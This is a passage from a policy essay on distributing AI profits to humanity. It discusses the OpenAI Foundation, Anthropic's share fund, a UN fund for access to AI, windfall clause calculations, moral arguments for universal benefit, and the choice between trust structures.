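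The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation began the year with only $14 million and the restructuring came in October. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants in roughly the last eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

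As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It may not use them to enrich insiders. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce these duties in court, but members of the public generally cannot. American law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it can decide how fast to spend.

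The mission also gives nobody a right to be paid. The OpenAI Foundation funds disease research, community groups and work on AI's dangers, and its directors could reasonably say that each of these benefits humanity. By contrast, under the Windfall Trust's design, a woman in rural Bangladesh would own a share of the fund and could claim her payment.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports concerns about the Foundation's independence. When the restructuring took effect, the boards of the Foundation and the company had nearly the same members. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded the company, is leading the Foundation's work on AI resilience, according to OpenAI. The Foundation also has a financial conflict, because almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If its directors made the company delay a profitable but dangerous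 model, they would reduce the money available for the Foundation's grants. A trustee that only held money could avoid this conflict by selling the shares and buying a wide range of investments.

Anthropic announced a smaller fund in October 2026. If shareholders approve, Anthropic would commit 5% of its shares, and its board could add 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions direct payments to particular groups as one possible use, for example in response to job losses. The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the shares would stay under Anthropic's control, unlike shares placed in a trust. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive the money (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*,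 2026).

### The UN fund and access to AI

The UN's own proposal is mainly about sharing access. In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by António Guterres, recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies would contribute money or computing power. The fund would help developers in poorer countries obtain computing time, data and testing tools so they could build or adapt AI systems themselves.

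States have been slow to take this up. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that month, they asked Guterres only for options for voluntary funding. The General Assembly has since created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which the same advisory body had also recommended, but no fund. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres asked for $3 billion, less than 2% of what the OpenAI Foundation held two months earlier. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, July 2026) still describes the fund as something Guterres has called for.

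Access to AI and money solve different problems. A farmer without a phone signal cannot use a free account with the best chatbot, but $50 might buy her seed. A Kenyan university with money to spend may find that larger customers have already bought the chips it needs, so a fund that had reserved computing time could help it more than cash would.

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing as a distinct goal, which includes compensating people for the work and creativity that went into AI's training data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept either money or access to the technology, provided people can use what they receive, and they note that two billion people lack the internet. They also see some advantages in technology over cash, because foreign aid often comes with conditions and mobile phones have helped poor countries a great deal. However, people in those countries mostly bought their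 own phones, which suggests they would also use money well.

Access to AI would be harder for a trustee to hold than money. A company can withdraw a donated service or offer an inferior version, but it cannot easily take back money it has paid. Someone must also decide who may use the most capable models and for what, since a model that helps one laboratory design a vaccine might help another design a weapon. A trustee of access would therefore face many of the security problems that make AI systems hard to supervise, whereas a trustee of money could largely avoid them.

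### What a windfall would pay

A rough calculation shows how large profits would have to be before a global payment mattered. It assumes illustrative round numbers for world output ($120 trillion a year), population (8.3 billion), official aid from rich countries ($180 billion a year), and the trust's administrative cost per person paid ($1 a year, including identity checks, transfer fees and staff). Aid exceeded $200 billion in 2024 and has fallen since.

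Under the schedule O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company that made $2 trillion in a year would owe $170.8 billion, or $20.58 for each person in the world. It would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion), and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion).

| The company's annual profit | It owes | Per person | Compared with official aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
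| $200 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.10 | 0.4% |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.46 | 2% |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $1.06 | 5% |
| $2 trillion | $170.8 billion | $20.58 | 95% |

Delivering payments to everyone would cost $8.3 billion. The trust could not afford this if the company made $500 billion. If the company made $1 trillion, the trust would have six cents left for each person. If the company made $2 trillion, running costs would take about 5% of the trust's money, and the trust would distribute nearly as much as all official aid.

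The poorest would gain far more if the trust paid only them. About one person in ten, or 830 million people, lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day. If the trust divided the $170.8 billion among them, each would receive about $205 a year after costs. Someone living on $3 a day has about $1,100 a year, so this would raise their income by nearly a fifth, and probably by more because a dollar buys more in a poor country.

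Under the schedule, a company could also reduce what it owes by splitting up. A company with $2 trillion in profit owes almost twenty times as much as one with $1 trillion. If the larger company split into two equal firms, they would owe $17.6 billion between them, and the trust would lose about 90% of its income. The trust could lose income in the same way, without any deliberate avoidance, if AI's profits were spread among model developers, chipmakers and cloud companies.

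OpenAI would currently owe nothing under the windfall clause. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so even if all of it were profit, it would fall below the first threshold of $120 billion. Yet the OpenAI Foundation's shares were already worth $167 billion, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect later. A trustee with shares can therefore start paying years before a windfall clause would. Even so, if the Foundation could sell all its shares at that valuation and divide the money equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive a single payment of about $20.

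### The moral case for universal benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They begin with obstetric forceps, which a London family of surgeons invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than a century. During that time, women and babies died in births that forceps might have made safe. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

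Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, starting with human rights. The 1948 Universal Declaration says everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. One of its drafters, René Cassin, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind. This argument is strongest for people who lack food, health care or schooling, and it no longer applies once they have these. It is also unclear why AI companies should pay, since states are normally responsible for human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when states fail, the duty passes to others who are able to help.

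Their second argument is that people who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. Although AI is very expensive to build, they argue that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. They admit that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country, and no child chooses where to be born. Critics can agree that this is unfair and still deny that it obliges an AI company to act. A related argument is that the rules of the world economy are unjust, so those who profit under them should help remedy the injustice.

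The argument that fits AI best is that developers built their systems from centuries of mathematics and science, and from an enormous amount of text and images that other people made. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not owe anything merely because a public good benefits them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI companies are not passive recipients, because they deliberately turn public knowledge into a commercial product. Critics may also doubt that a small child or a fisherman on a remote island has contributed to this knowledge. The reply is that nobody could work out each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to make sure everyone gains.

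Together these arguments make a good case that AI's owners owe other people something, but they do not settle how a trustee should divide the money. The rights argument supports paying the poorest first. The knowledge argument supports equal shares if nobody can measure contributions, though a writer whose books helped train a model might reasonably want more.

The claim is also weaker than the common heritage principle. Under that principle nobody may appropriate the seabed's minerals, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow inventors to own their technology and earn more from it than others do, rejecting only a right to keep all the benefits. They do not insist on a fund, and think ordinary sales might be enough for some technologies, although they doubt that markets alone would be enough for advanced AI. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, so the argument applies to his own employer, but it leaves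 the company a great deal of choice about how to comply.

### Objections to a global trust

No one can consent to a trust on behalf of humanity. The inhabitants of the trust territories did not negotiate the terms of their trusteeship, and a fund run from New York or San Francisco might repeat that mistake. But giving people money requires less consent than governing them. The nephew did not agree to his trust either, and anyone who did not want a payment could refuse it.

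Consent matters much more if people have to give something up to receive the benefits. Yelizarova suggests a bargain in which AI companies get broad exemptions from copyright law in exchange for a living income for the rest of society. A trustee could not fairly make that bargain for a Nigerian novelist who had never heard of it. Legislatures would have to decide, but a fund limited to voluntary gifts would avoid the problem.

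It is harder to explain why companies or their governments would pay. Companies might pay for goodwill or protection. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Those motives would lead a company to share its wealth with the government that regulates it rather than with the world.

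Voters in the countries that host AI companies also have reason to want the money themselves. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans favour making AI companies hand half their stock to a wealth fund. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Sam Altman's 2021 plan for sharing company stock would have paid only American citizens.

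O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a windfall clause needs only a company's signature, not a political majority, and that it can send money abroad, which taxes usually do not do. They also suggest that the clause could release a company if its payments and taxes together became too high. Companies would then be more willing to sign, but the host government could end the payments by raising taxes. Yelizarova expects governments to become more willing in a crisis, as they were when they founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1944. That may happen, but the countries that host AI companies would probably help their own unemployed first.

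Governments in the receiving countries might take the money too. A trust could reduce this risk by paying people directly, perhaps through their phones, and publishing what it sent to each district. It would still need a reliable list of who was alive and where they lived, and governments keep most such lists. A government could also cut pensions by the amount of the new payment. Direct payment makes it easier to see when a government is taking the money. The trust could then threaten to stop paying, but stopping would punish the people it was meant to help.

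Even honest payments can be wasted if people do not understand what they own. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply because they needed cash. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better partly because its government explained the scheme first. A trust could prevent such sales by making each person's share impossible to sell, like a state pension.

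Recipients might also get money without any say over AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat a right to benefit from AI as separate from a right to take part in governing it, and regard both as important. A trust could let recipients elect some of its trustees and sue it over missing payments, which would give them more power than the beneficiaries of Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangements have. They still couldn't stop a dangerous model or save their jobs, and a payment of $20.58 would give someone who lost a salary to AI little reason to feel like an owner.

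### Private trust, treaty fund or UN organ

A private trust would be the quickest to set up. A company could transfer shares to it immediately, and the trustees could pay people in any country that allowed the payments. But the company would probably write the rules and choose the first trustees, as Anthropic did for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Private law allows a wider group to share control. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is a Swiss foundation that has distributed tens of billions of dollars. Its board includes donor and recipient governments, companies and representatives of affected communities. An AI fund could copy this structure without a treaty, although the Global Fund depends on donors who can reduce their contributions.

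States that wanted compulsory payments would need national laws and probably a treaty to coordinate them. Governments could then tax AI profits at a common rate and pass on a fixed share, which would close some of the loopholes in a voluntary clause. But a treaty without the United States would not cover the largest AI companies. Even willing members might take decades to agree on a formula, judging by the seabed regime's unfinished negotiations over sharing revenue.

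The UN can already manage a large fund without a principal organ dedicated to it. Its staff pension fund, which the General Assembly set up by resolution in the 1940s, holds more than $90 billion for current and former employees and their families. Members can appeal to a UN tribunal if the fund refuses a benefit. Paying billions of people would be a much larger task than paying retired officials, but the Assembly could also create a fund for AI benefits by resolution.

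UN ownership would give the fund unusual protection from a host government, because a 1946 convention exempts the organization's assets from direct taxes and seizure. The same convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits in national courts, so recipients could not sue unless the UN set up a tribunal for them.

The Trusteeship Council would be better suited to checking such a fund than to running it. Its old methods would work fairly well for monitoring payments. It could send the fund's managers a yearly questionnaire, hear petitions from people who had not been paid, and send missions to see whether payments had arrived. Payments to a village are much easier to inspect than an AI model's hidden abilities, and financial accounts contain fewer secrets for the Council to keep. But an Assembly committee could do the same work with a broader membership and without a Charter amendment.

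Making a principal organ the trustee would mainly give the fund more standing. People might trust the fund more if it answered to a permanent part of the UN rather than to a company. A principal organ would also be harder to abolish than a committee of the Assembly, which could matter to recipients relying on payments for decades. It would do little to persuade companies to contribute, since neither body can tax them.
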